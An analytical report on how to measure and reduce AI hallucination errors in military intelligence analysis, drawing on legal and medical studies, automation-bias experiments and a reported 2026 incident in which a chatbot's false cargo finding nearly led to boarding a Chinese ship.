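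Fan and colleagues suspect that models get titles and names right more often than details because titles and names appear all over the internet, while the details are usually only in the full text. That explanation should also apply to widely cited military documents. It would not apply to a secret report that no model has seen in training, but retrieval gives the model the report's name anyway. An analyst with a retrieval tool should therefore expect few invented report numbers and more citations of real reports for claims that are not in them.

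Other patterns carry over less reliably. Over a long conversation, hallucinations became more frequent in law, medicine and research but less frequent in coding. In the first three fields, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the false references from their first answers. Fan and colleagues explain that the coding conversations began with a broad request and narrowed to a single function or fault, which left less room for invention. An analyst's session may resemble the coding conversations if she starts with the whole night's traffic and narrows to one message, but errors will probably accumulate if each question builds on the last answer.

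Civilian tests are also a poor guide to errors that depend on the material a model is given. Researchers write the false premises in a legal test, so the test can show that a model accepts false premises but not how often it will repeat a falsehood that an adversary designed for that model and the analyst using it.

### The case for treating civilian rates as a floor

One can argue that military error rates must be at least as high as those in law and medicine because models would be working under worse conditions. Courts publish their rulings and doctors can examine a patient again, but an intelligence file has gaps, may contain deliberate falsehoods and covers many facts too recent or too secret to be in any training text.

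*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes a similar argument within law, about people who represent themselves in court. They leave out facts, use everyday words for legal concepts and start from popular misconceptions about the law. The paper finds it plausible that such questions lead to even more hallucinations than legal tests have found, especially when the model accepts the user's mistaken premise, but it has no measured rate for these users.

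Analysts also have to compare documents, for example to decide whether two reports describe the same convoy. In the nearest legal counterpart, Dahl and colleagues asked models whether one court case agreed with another. Hallucination rates were near 50%, about what guessing would produce. The models dated from 2023, so newer ones may well do better.

The argument holds for a single kind of question asked under worse conditions. If a tool misreads 5% of clear documents, it is very unlikely to misread fewer of them when a fifth of the words are missing. But the argument doesn't extend to a whole job, because the mix of tasks differs. The legal rates of 58 to 88% came from closed-book questions about obscure cases. Summarising a clear report that is already in the prompt is far easier, and an analyst may spend most of her day doing that. She is also a trained user who knows the terms of her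 field, unlike many people who represent themselves in court.

The order of difficulty among fields is not fixed either. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 41 points higher in medicine than in law, but with web search it was 4 points lower. The legal rate was therefore a lower bound for the medical rate only without web search.

### The case that they overstate military error

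Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult questions, Jackson and colleagues filtered theirs to challenge leading models, and developers have since replaced the models the researchers tested. The opposing argument is that the published rates are therefore too high to apply to a current tool.

A better model can also hallucinate much less on the same questions with the same documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) paired several models with two search methods and tested them on two sets of legal questions. On general research questions, systems built on the small Llama 3 8B hallucinated in up to 46.6% of their answers. GPT-5's rates were consistently low on questions about simple facts, and reached 0% in several settings. A buyer with only the Llama figures would have greatly overestimated the errors of a system built on GPT-5.

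Newer models don't always hallucinate less. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.5 still hallucinated 33.0% of its claims with web search. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues asked follow-up questions and required a source for every factual claim. But an intelligence agency would have a similar requirement for sources. The rate also depended on how long the model reasoned before answering. Without web search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its legal claims with reasoning turned off and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Models released since may do much better at any setting.

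The objection that hard test questions overstate the hallucination rate holds only if the tool's actual work is easier than the test. Analysts can look up easy facts themselves, so they may save the difficult questions for the tool, just as lawyers do most of their research when the law is unsettled.

The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different terms in the weighting formula. The claim that civilian rates are a floor is mostly about the unmeasured 40% of the analyst's work, while the claim that they overstate error is mostly about the measured 60%. Suppose both are right, so that a newer model lowers the measured rate from 20% to 5% and the unmeasured questions are at least as hard as the measured ones. The overall rate then lies between 5% and 43%. Narrowing that range much further would require testing the tool on the unmeasured questions, many of which have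 no answer key.

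## Measuring error when the truth is scarce, late or secret

Evaluators can usually take the correct answers for legal and medical tests from court records and patients' charts. An intelligence analyst may have to wait for events or find a new source to learn the correct answer, and sometimes never learns it.

| Question | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Did the court reverse the decision? | The published ruling | At once |
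| Is the patient allergic to penicillin? | The chart, or a test | Within days |
| Which treatment suits this patient best? | A guideline or a panel of doctors | Within weeks, though the panel may split |
| Will the brigade cross the border by June? | The event | In June |
| Is the building still a command post? | An agent, a captured document or nothing | Perhaps never |

The people who test the tool may also lack an answer that others have. For example, another agency may have an agent inside the building and refuse to share what it knows.

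Some questions have no single right answer. Two analysts with the same facts may disagree about how serious a threat a brigade poses because they weigh those facts differently. The best available test of a tool's threat judgments is therefore to compare them with the spread of expert opinion. If experts agree with one another on 70% of such judgments and the tool agrees with them on 65%, it would be wrong to call the other 35% hallucinations. Whether a building houses a command post, however, does have a right answer, which the enemy's officers know even if the evaluators don't. Evaluators who mix the two kinds of question will either count differences of opinion as errors or overlook real errors.

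### Asking the same question again

The easiest substitute for an answer key is to repeat the question. Dahl and colleagues had no key for five of their fourteen legal tasks, such as stating the core legal question in a case. They asked each question twice, at a temperature of one, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be true, so every contradiction reveals at least one false answer, even if nobody knows the right one. They estimated a hallucination rate of at least 59% for the core legal question this way.

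They call the figure a lower bound because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. When they asked what had happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation had ended there, but the Court often sends cases back to a lower court. GPT-4 seldom contradicted itself on this question, so its measured hallucination rate was low, and probably lower than the true rate.

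The contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of questions for which at least one of two answers was false, but it can overstate the share of single answers that were false. One answer in a contradictory pair may be right, so contradictions on 59% of questions guarantee only that at least about 30% of single answers were false. If a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will contradict itself on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of questions, nearly twice its true hallucination rate of 10%.

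More repetitions give a finer measure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose an analyst asks ten times on which day a convoy left. If all ten answers give the same day, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two days, it is 0.69, and if every answer gives a different day, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

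Farquhar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording instead of the meaning.

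Grouping answers by meaning can fail when they differ only in precision. A model asked when a British broadcaster's digital service had started sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The answers were consistent, but the software put them into two groups and flagged a likely error. Military reports often give the same place or time with different precision, so they would probably cause many such false alarms.

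### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, as Sebastian Farquhar said when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method. Later tests suggest that this is a serious limitation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all of 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores on repeated errors follow almost by definition, since a repeated error has an entropy near zero. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so the errors that remain as models grow are harder to detect this way.

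In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that standard semantic entropy also did poorly on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of questions. Across the models they tested, all the samples fell into one group in 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the question set. This was partly because the grouping relied on a rough measure of how similar two texts are. A measure that kept the small differences between samples, which the standard method missed, raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques.

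Long answers make detection even harder. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims directly after it. In four small models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a false claim is in the text, the model continues from it with little variation. An evaluator who uses semantic entropy to check a summary of a night's intercepts should therefore read the sentences after a flagged one, even if the software has passed them.

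Rewording the question and letting the model admit doubt helps with repeated errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Of the questions a model first got wrong, it answered more than 60% correctly under some other wording or setting, and about ten rewordings were enough to sort the errors reliably. Another 36% stayed wrong in every version, without any sign of doubt. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors.

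The other change is to ask a different model. In Tan and colleagues' study, a second, larger model from another developer repeated the first model's error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model had repeated one. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning when each model gives the same answer every time.

Neither change helps much when the error is in the file. If an adversary has planted a report that the building is empty, ten samples from two models may all repeat the claim. The entropy will then be zero because the models read the report correctly. Semantic entropy also only ranks answers from doubtful to consistent, and turning that ranking into a hallucination rate requires some answers whose truth is known.

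### Checking the answer against its source

An evaluator can also check whether the cited report supports the claim. A careful reader can do this with the report alone, without any knowledge of the enemy. The check catches misgrounded answers and works equally well on secret documents.

Checking a tool's claims against the reports it cites does not show whether those reports are true. Suppose a tool makes 100 claims and the cited reports support 95 of them, but one supported claim in ten repeats an error in the report. The check counts 5 faulty claims and misses the 9 or 10 supported claims that are false. Some of the 5 unsupported claims may be true, so the share of unsupported claims is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of false ones.

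This number is still useful as a measure of the tool alone. The agency can estimate separately how often its reports are wrong, for example by following up a random sample of old ones. With both numbers, it can tell whether to spend money on a better model or on better sources.

### Past cases

Evaluators can also use old cases whose outcomes are now known. They give the tool the file as it stood on a certain day and compare its answer with what happened. But the model's training data may have included the outcome. Suppose the tool is right on 95% of cases whose outcomes were in the training data and on 60% of others. If the training data covers four fifths of the test cases, the tool will score 88% on the test and 60% on live work.

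Dahl and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. The models had probably read many of the court opinions, which was acceptable because the study tested what the models had learned from them. The answers came from separate databases that the models had probably not seen. That separation is rarely possible with an old intelligence case, because histories and news reports give the outcome along with the events.

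Removing names and dates helps only if the model can't recognise the case without them. Cases that ended after the model's training text was collected are safer, but there are fewer of them, and each new model is trained on more recent text. Files that stayed secret avoid the problem if no account of the outcome has appeared in public. But they are biased, because the truth comes out more often in some kinds of case than in others. For example, an invasion becomes public knowledge, while a plan that the adversary quietly dropped may never become known.

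### Scoring forecasts after the event

The answer to a forecasting question cannot be in the tool's training text, because nobody knows the outcome when the tool answers. The best example of scoring intelligence forecasts used human analysts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 Canadian analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Two outside experts then determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

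Much of the analysts' work could not be scored this way.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of these 1,514 forecasts. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which takes the stated probability into account:

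B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the analyst gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident errors add the most. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They would have scored 0.240 if they had always given the overall frequency of the events.

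The analysts were too cautious. Their forecasts matched events better after Mandel and Barnes moved each probability further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%. This cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Dahl and colleagues found that language models were overconfident about court cases, so the same correction could make a model's forecasts worse.

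Mandel and Barnes checked whether the exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The error score rose to 0.090 when they restored the unclear outcomes as partial or even results, and to 0.097 when they restored the forecasts without numbers as 50%. Both are still good scores, but the test was lenient. A confident forecast scores at most 0.25 if the evaluator records the outcome as half true, and up to 1 if it was wrong. Mandel and Barnes also left out explanatory judgments, such as why something happened, which made up a quarter of the total.

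*Assessing estimative accuracy* argues that agencies could score far more intelligence estimates than people usually assume, and points out that these estimates deal with the present as well as the future. An evaluator can sometimes turn a question about the present into a forecast. If a building is a command post, for instance, its radio traffic should resume within two days of an evacuation. That forecast is easy to score, but silence would be only weak evidence that the staff had left for good.

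The tool itself has to state the probability. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* discusses a study in which people read reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. Their estimates closely followed their own forecasts. A grader who has to decide what a model meant by "may" would probably also follow their own forecast.

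Forecast scores also arrive late. Some of the Canadian forecasts covered events more than six months away, far beyond the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. Scores on forecasts about next week could arrive in time to affect a purchase, but they would be weak evidence of how well a model judges long-term plans.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

All these methods need a person or a model to mark the answers, and the marks contain errors too. Let sensitivity be the share of hallucinations that the grader marks as such, and specificity the share of sound answers that the grader passes. If the true hallucination rate is r, the grader will report

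observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the hallucinations the grader caught, and the second counts the sound answers marked by mistake. Solving for r gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. The table applies it to three graders who all report a rate of 20%.

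| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |

Out of 1,000 answers, the first grader catches 117 of the 167 hallucinations and wrongly marks 83 of the 833 sound answers, for a total of 200 marked answers. The third grader's marks are all mistakes. The legal studies reported how often graders agreed, but that can't replace measuring how many hallucinations a grader catches and how many sound answers it wrongly marks, because two graders may make the same mistake.

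To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator needs a sample of answers already known to be sound or hallucinated. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this sample in the result. Suppose the first grader marked 200 answers, and the evaluator estimated its sensitivity from 100 known hallucinations and its specificity from 100 sound answers. The simple version of their formula gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 29% around the corrected rate of 17%. A corrected result can therefore look less precise than an uncorrected one, because its interval includes uncertainty about the grader's errors.

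The correction is unreliable when the grader is poor. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in either greatly change the result, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a model grader found no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23. The formula then gives zero or less, so only human review could reveal the true rate.

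The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the real work as on the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption when it applies a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, to 65,704 pairs. In intelligence, the cases with known answers are probably easier to grade. A grader who does well on them may miss more errors in the rest, which would make the corrected rate too low. For disputed judgments, the correction is meaningless unless the experts first agree on a rule for what counts as right.

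### When only some outputs are followed up

An agency may learn through its routine work whether some of a tool's outputs were correct, for example when it examines the site of a strike. If it examines some kinds of site more often than others, the error rate it measures can be biased. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes on targets that a tool proposed, and 100 of them hit the wrong thing. The true error rate is 10%, but the rate among the strikes the force assesses depends on which ones it chooses.

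| Wrong strikes assessed | Correct strikes assessed | Errors found | Strikes assessed | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 10 | 370 | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 240 | 25% |

The second row could describe a force that mostly confirms its successes, such as strikes where drone video showed ammunition exploding. The third row could describe a force that mainly investigates after complaints of civilian deaths. Assessing more strikes does not remove the bias, since the force in the second row assesses the most strikes and gets the lowest figure.

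An evaluator who doesn't know how the force chose which strikes to assess can only put bounds on the error rate. If the force assessed 300 of 1,000 strikes and found 30 errors, the true rate lies between 3% (if all the other strikes were correct) and 73% (if all the others were wrong). A random sample of 100 strikes, each fully investigated, would be much more informative, because it would have ordinary sampling error but no bias from how the strikes were chosen. Investigators won't be able to reach some sites, and the evaluator should report how many, because those strikes may differ from the rest.

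Strikes also provide no evidence about proposals that nobody acted on. If analysts reject the tool's weakest proposals, strike results measure the combined accuracy of the tool and the analysts. Nobody checks the buildings that the tool never proposed either, so its detection rate is unknown. Estimating that rate would require examining a random sample of those buildings, which takes a lot of work when targets are rare.

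### What Directive 203 would let an evaluator score

Reviewers can score some qualities of an intelligence product the day it appears. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out many of them in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive applies to all the agencies' analysis and requires each agency to review its products against the standards. The official page *IC Analytic Standards* dates their latest approval to June 2023.

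| What the directive asks for | What an evaluator can score at once | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the sources, including their age and possible deception | Whether the answer gives these details and they match the file | Whether the sources are right |
| The likelihood of major judgments, in set terms | Whether the answer uses the terms consistently | Whether the probabilities are right |
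| Information kept apart from assumptions and judgments | Whether the file contains everything presented as information | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Plausible alternatives | Whether the answer discusses a serious rival explanation | Which explanation is true |
| Changes from earlier analysis | Whether the answer explains a new conclusion | Whether the change was justified |

These checks would catch faults that a hallucination rate misses. When Li and colleagues gave models conflicting reports about a battlefield, the models tended to use one and ignore the other. The directive requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, so an evaluator who didn't know which report was true could still mark down a plan that ignored one of them.

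The directive's terms for likelihood also make later scoring easier. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. If a tool calls 100 events likely and only 40 happen, it has overstated the odds. The directive treats the analyst's confidence separately, basing it on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A tool can therefore report low confidence in a judgment that something is very likely, and an evaluator should not use the confidence level as a probability.

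A tool that abstains often may have a low hallucination rate and still fail the standards. ODNI tells analysts not to reduce their risk of being wrong by avoiding difficult judgments. An analyst who can't tell whether the building is in use can still write that the chance is roughly even, explain what information is missing, and name the evidence that would change her view. A test based on the directive should give a tool more credit for doing the same than for answering only "I don't know".

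A well-sourced answer with a careful statement of likelihood can still be false. ODNI accepts that evaluators can judge accuracy only "when all necessary information is available". Scores on the other standards may also be unreliable. van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, asks whether ODNI's rating scale gives consistent results and whether it measures the quality of analysis. An agency could test the scale's consistency by having two evaluators rate the same 50 answers separately. To find out whether high ratings go with accurate answers, it would again need cases in which the truth came out.

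## Checking the output, and the errors that survive it

A hallucination rate describes a tool's raw answers, but a commander usually sees what is left after somebody has read those answers and corrected some of them. The errors that remain are the residual error. If r is the hallucination rate, as a share of answers, and c is the share of hallucinations that checkers catch and correct, the residual error is

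r × (1 − c)

At a rate of 17%, 1,000 answers contain 170 hallucinations. The table shows how many remain after checking, both at that rate and at a lower one.

| Hallucination rate | Share caught | Hallucinations in 1,000 answers | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 90% | 170 | 17 |
| 17% | 50% | 170 | 85 |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 |

Suppose two tools each give 1,000 answers. The first is wrong 5% of the time, and its careless users catch half of the 50 errors, which leaves 25. The second is wrong 17% of the time, but its careful users catch 90% of the 170 errors, which leaves 17. Users of the first tool would have to catch about two thirds of its errors to match that. They may not, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking for one. A better model's errors may also be harder to notice.

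The formula assumes that checkers replace each false answer they find with a true one. If they can only delete it, catching half of the errors leaves 85 false answers among 915, or 9.3%. The formula also doesn't account for sound answers that checkers wrongly reject. A checker who rejected every answer would catch every hallucination but leave the commander with no answers.

### What decides how many errors people catch

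Time is the first limit on checking. The postgraduates who checked citations for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, an analyst with an hour can check 12 of the 50 statements in a long summary. If she picks them at random and notices 90% of the errors in them, she will catch on average about 22% of the summary's errors (c = 0.24 × 0.9). She will do better to start with the statements that could lead someone to act.

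Targeting can leave even less time for checking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If 20 people split 1,000 proposals among themselves over a 12-hour shift, they would have about 14 minutes for each. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says the pressure to find targets grows as a conflict goes on, because a force works through its prepared list in about two weeks and then wants more.

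The checker also needs access to the sources. If she can open the documents behind only 60% of the claims, she can catch few errors in the rest beyond contradictions and obviously implausible statements. And she needs enough skill to recognise an error. A supply officer would notice that a model had described ammunition as repair parts, while a new analyst might miss it.

Finally, it matters whether the checker is independent of whoever or whatever made the error. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 answers, and each would catch half of the 170 hallucinations working alone. If the errors that the first person misses are no harder for the second, about 43 survive. If the second person misses exactly the same ones, 85 survive and the second check has achieved nothing. In general, the residual error after two checks is

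r × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where c₂ is the share that the second checker catches of the errors the first one missed. An agency that measures each checker separately and multiplies the results will usually be too optimistic, because some errors are hard for everybody.

The second checker can be another model. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from a different developer repeated fewer than one in ten of the errors that the first model made every time. This is a good reason to use a second model, but two models, like two analysts, are little help to each other if both have read the same planted report. An independent check therefore needs different information as well as a different checker.

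### A citation, a clinical note and an intelligence claim

The next table uses invented numbers to show how these limits combine. Each tool starts with 170 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, so only the checking differs. The share of hallucinations caught is the product of the three columns before it, which assumes that errors are equally common in the claims the checker reaches and in those she doesn't.

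| What the checker examines | Can open the source | Has time to look | Notices the error | Share caught | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited court case exists | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 17 |
| Whether a clinical note matches the consultation | 100% | 80% | 70% | 56% | 75 |
| Whether an intelligence claim follows from secret fragments | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% | 134 |

Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists. Many court filings still cite invented cases, mostly because people skip this check. Confirming what a real case held takes longer.

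The doctor who signs a clinical note was in the room, so unlike any later reader, she can compare the note with her memory of the conversation. She can also ask the patient again if something looks odd. But she may sign the notes at the end of a long day, when omissions are especially easy to miss.

An intelligence claim can be false even when every source is genuine. Suppose a cargo list includes a machine part, an intercepted call mentions an urgent delivery, and a company register links the buyer to a weapons laboratory. A model may wrongly conclude that the ship is carrying parts for the laboratory. A checker who opens all three documents will find each one quoted correctly. To catch the error, she has to redo the inference, asking whether the call was about this ship and whether the part has ordinary uses. She may not be cleared to read the intercept, and waiting for someone who is delays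 the check while the ship is under way.

### Experiments in which people received wrong advice

Even people with the time and access to check a machine's output may accept it with too little scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School measured this bias toward chatbots in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (January 2026). In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

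Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot while solving puzzles, and used hidden instructions to make it right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender".

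People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its advice about four times in five. If analysts did the same, c would be about 20%, and some 136 of the 170 hallucinations would survive. In a later experiment, small payments for right answers and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, to about two in five. At that rate, about 100 hallucinations would survive. The feedback would be harder to copy in intelligence work than the payments, because someone would already have to know the right answer to tell an analyst immediately that hers was wrong.

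Shaw and Nave concealed the errors from participants, so their experiments don't support Defense One's description of people relying on an AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The participants seem to have believed the chatbot, which is less strange and probably harder to correct.

The same numbers can also support using the tool. If it is right 83% of the time, the average effect is 0.83 × 25 − 0.17 × 15, a gain of about 18 points, despite the surrender. The gain would be smaller for experts, who get more right without help and so have more to lose from bad advice. The average also doesn't reflect how serious individual errors are. A navy might accept a tool that improves most of its reports, but not if one of the remaining errors sends a boarding party onto the wrong ship.

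Doctors are a closer comparison, since they are trained to question a diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. One group got sound advice on all six, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three.

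Across all six cases, the doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when the advice on three of the cases contained errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Training evidently did not make the doctors immune to the errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so its results can't show whether it did.

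Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays that were shown with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. An agency that gives a tool to junior analysts so that senior ones can do other work may therefore lower c without noticing. The software in this experiment was not a language model, but a confidently written paragraph is probably at least as hard to reject as a suggested rating.

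Showing users a model's reasoning is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians advice from image-reading software. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the image behind its advice, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results could have been due to chance. The clinicians did not reliably discount the advice even though the highlighting sometimes pointed at irrelevant features.

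Making people think before they see the answer has worked better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, people had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but users liked them least. An agency could require an analyst to write down her own view of the cargo before opening the tool's. The rule would take up time the tool was meant to save, so she would have a reason to get round it.

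The experiment closest to a military decision is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first made their own identification, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was said to be and looked at who switched.

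People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn measured their knowledge instead of changing it, so the result does not prove that a short course makes people more prone to the bias. It is still a reason for caution about very large programmes like GenAI.mil, where many users presumably know a little about AI.

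None of this research directly measures c for an intelligence unit, but it suggests that 90% is optimistic for people who see the machine's answer first and have little time. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how the tools affect its users' judgement, and a former official suggested that the pace of deployment was the reason.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four unnamed sources.

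An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells the CNN story, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

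The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board, according to CNN as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

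CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). It is also unclear how the error arose. The chatbot may have invented a detail, misread the manifest or joined two unrelated records.

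The retellings disagree about smaller points. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii, while Ynet describes an analyst at Special Operations Command working with information from the Pacific command. Raw Story reports that the command and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, but Ynet and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) say neither responded. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. No official has confirmed the story on the record, and none of these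 replies is a denial.

If the account is right, the error got past the analyst and everyone who received the report and began planning. The second use of AI probably helped it go unnoticed. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally take that format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources, but software can now produce it without anyone doing so. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who has studied how language models make people's writing more uniform, told Defense One that such text "washes away signals about who the author is". Readers might have doubted the analysis more if it had been clumsily written and labeled as a chatbot's work.

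The last check worked, but this doesn't prove that human review catches such errors, because the approaching operation may have prompted the officials to look again. Few reports lead anyone to launch aircraft. A false statement that only adds a company to a watch list, or moves a patrol a few miles, may never get a second reading. If so, people catch the largest share of errors in the most dramatic claims and a smaller share in the routine ones that fill most files. A second reading makes sense for dramatic claims anyway, because most reports of something as rare as nuclear smuggling are likely to be false alarms.

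A common rule might make that second reading depend less on luck. According to Ornedo, CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output. Agencies could label every AI-assisted judgement and attach the underlying documents, so that a reader can see what to check. The officials in this case seem to have learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated.

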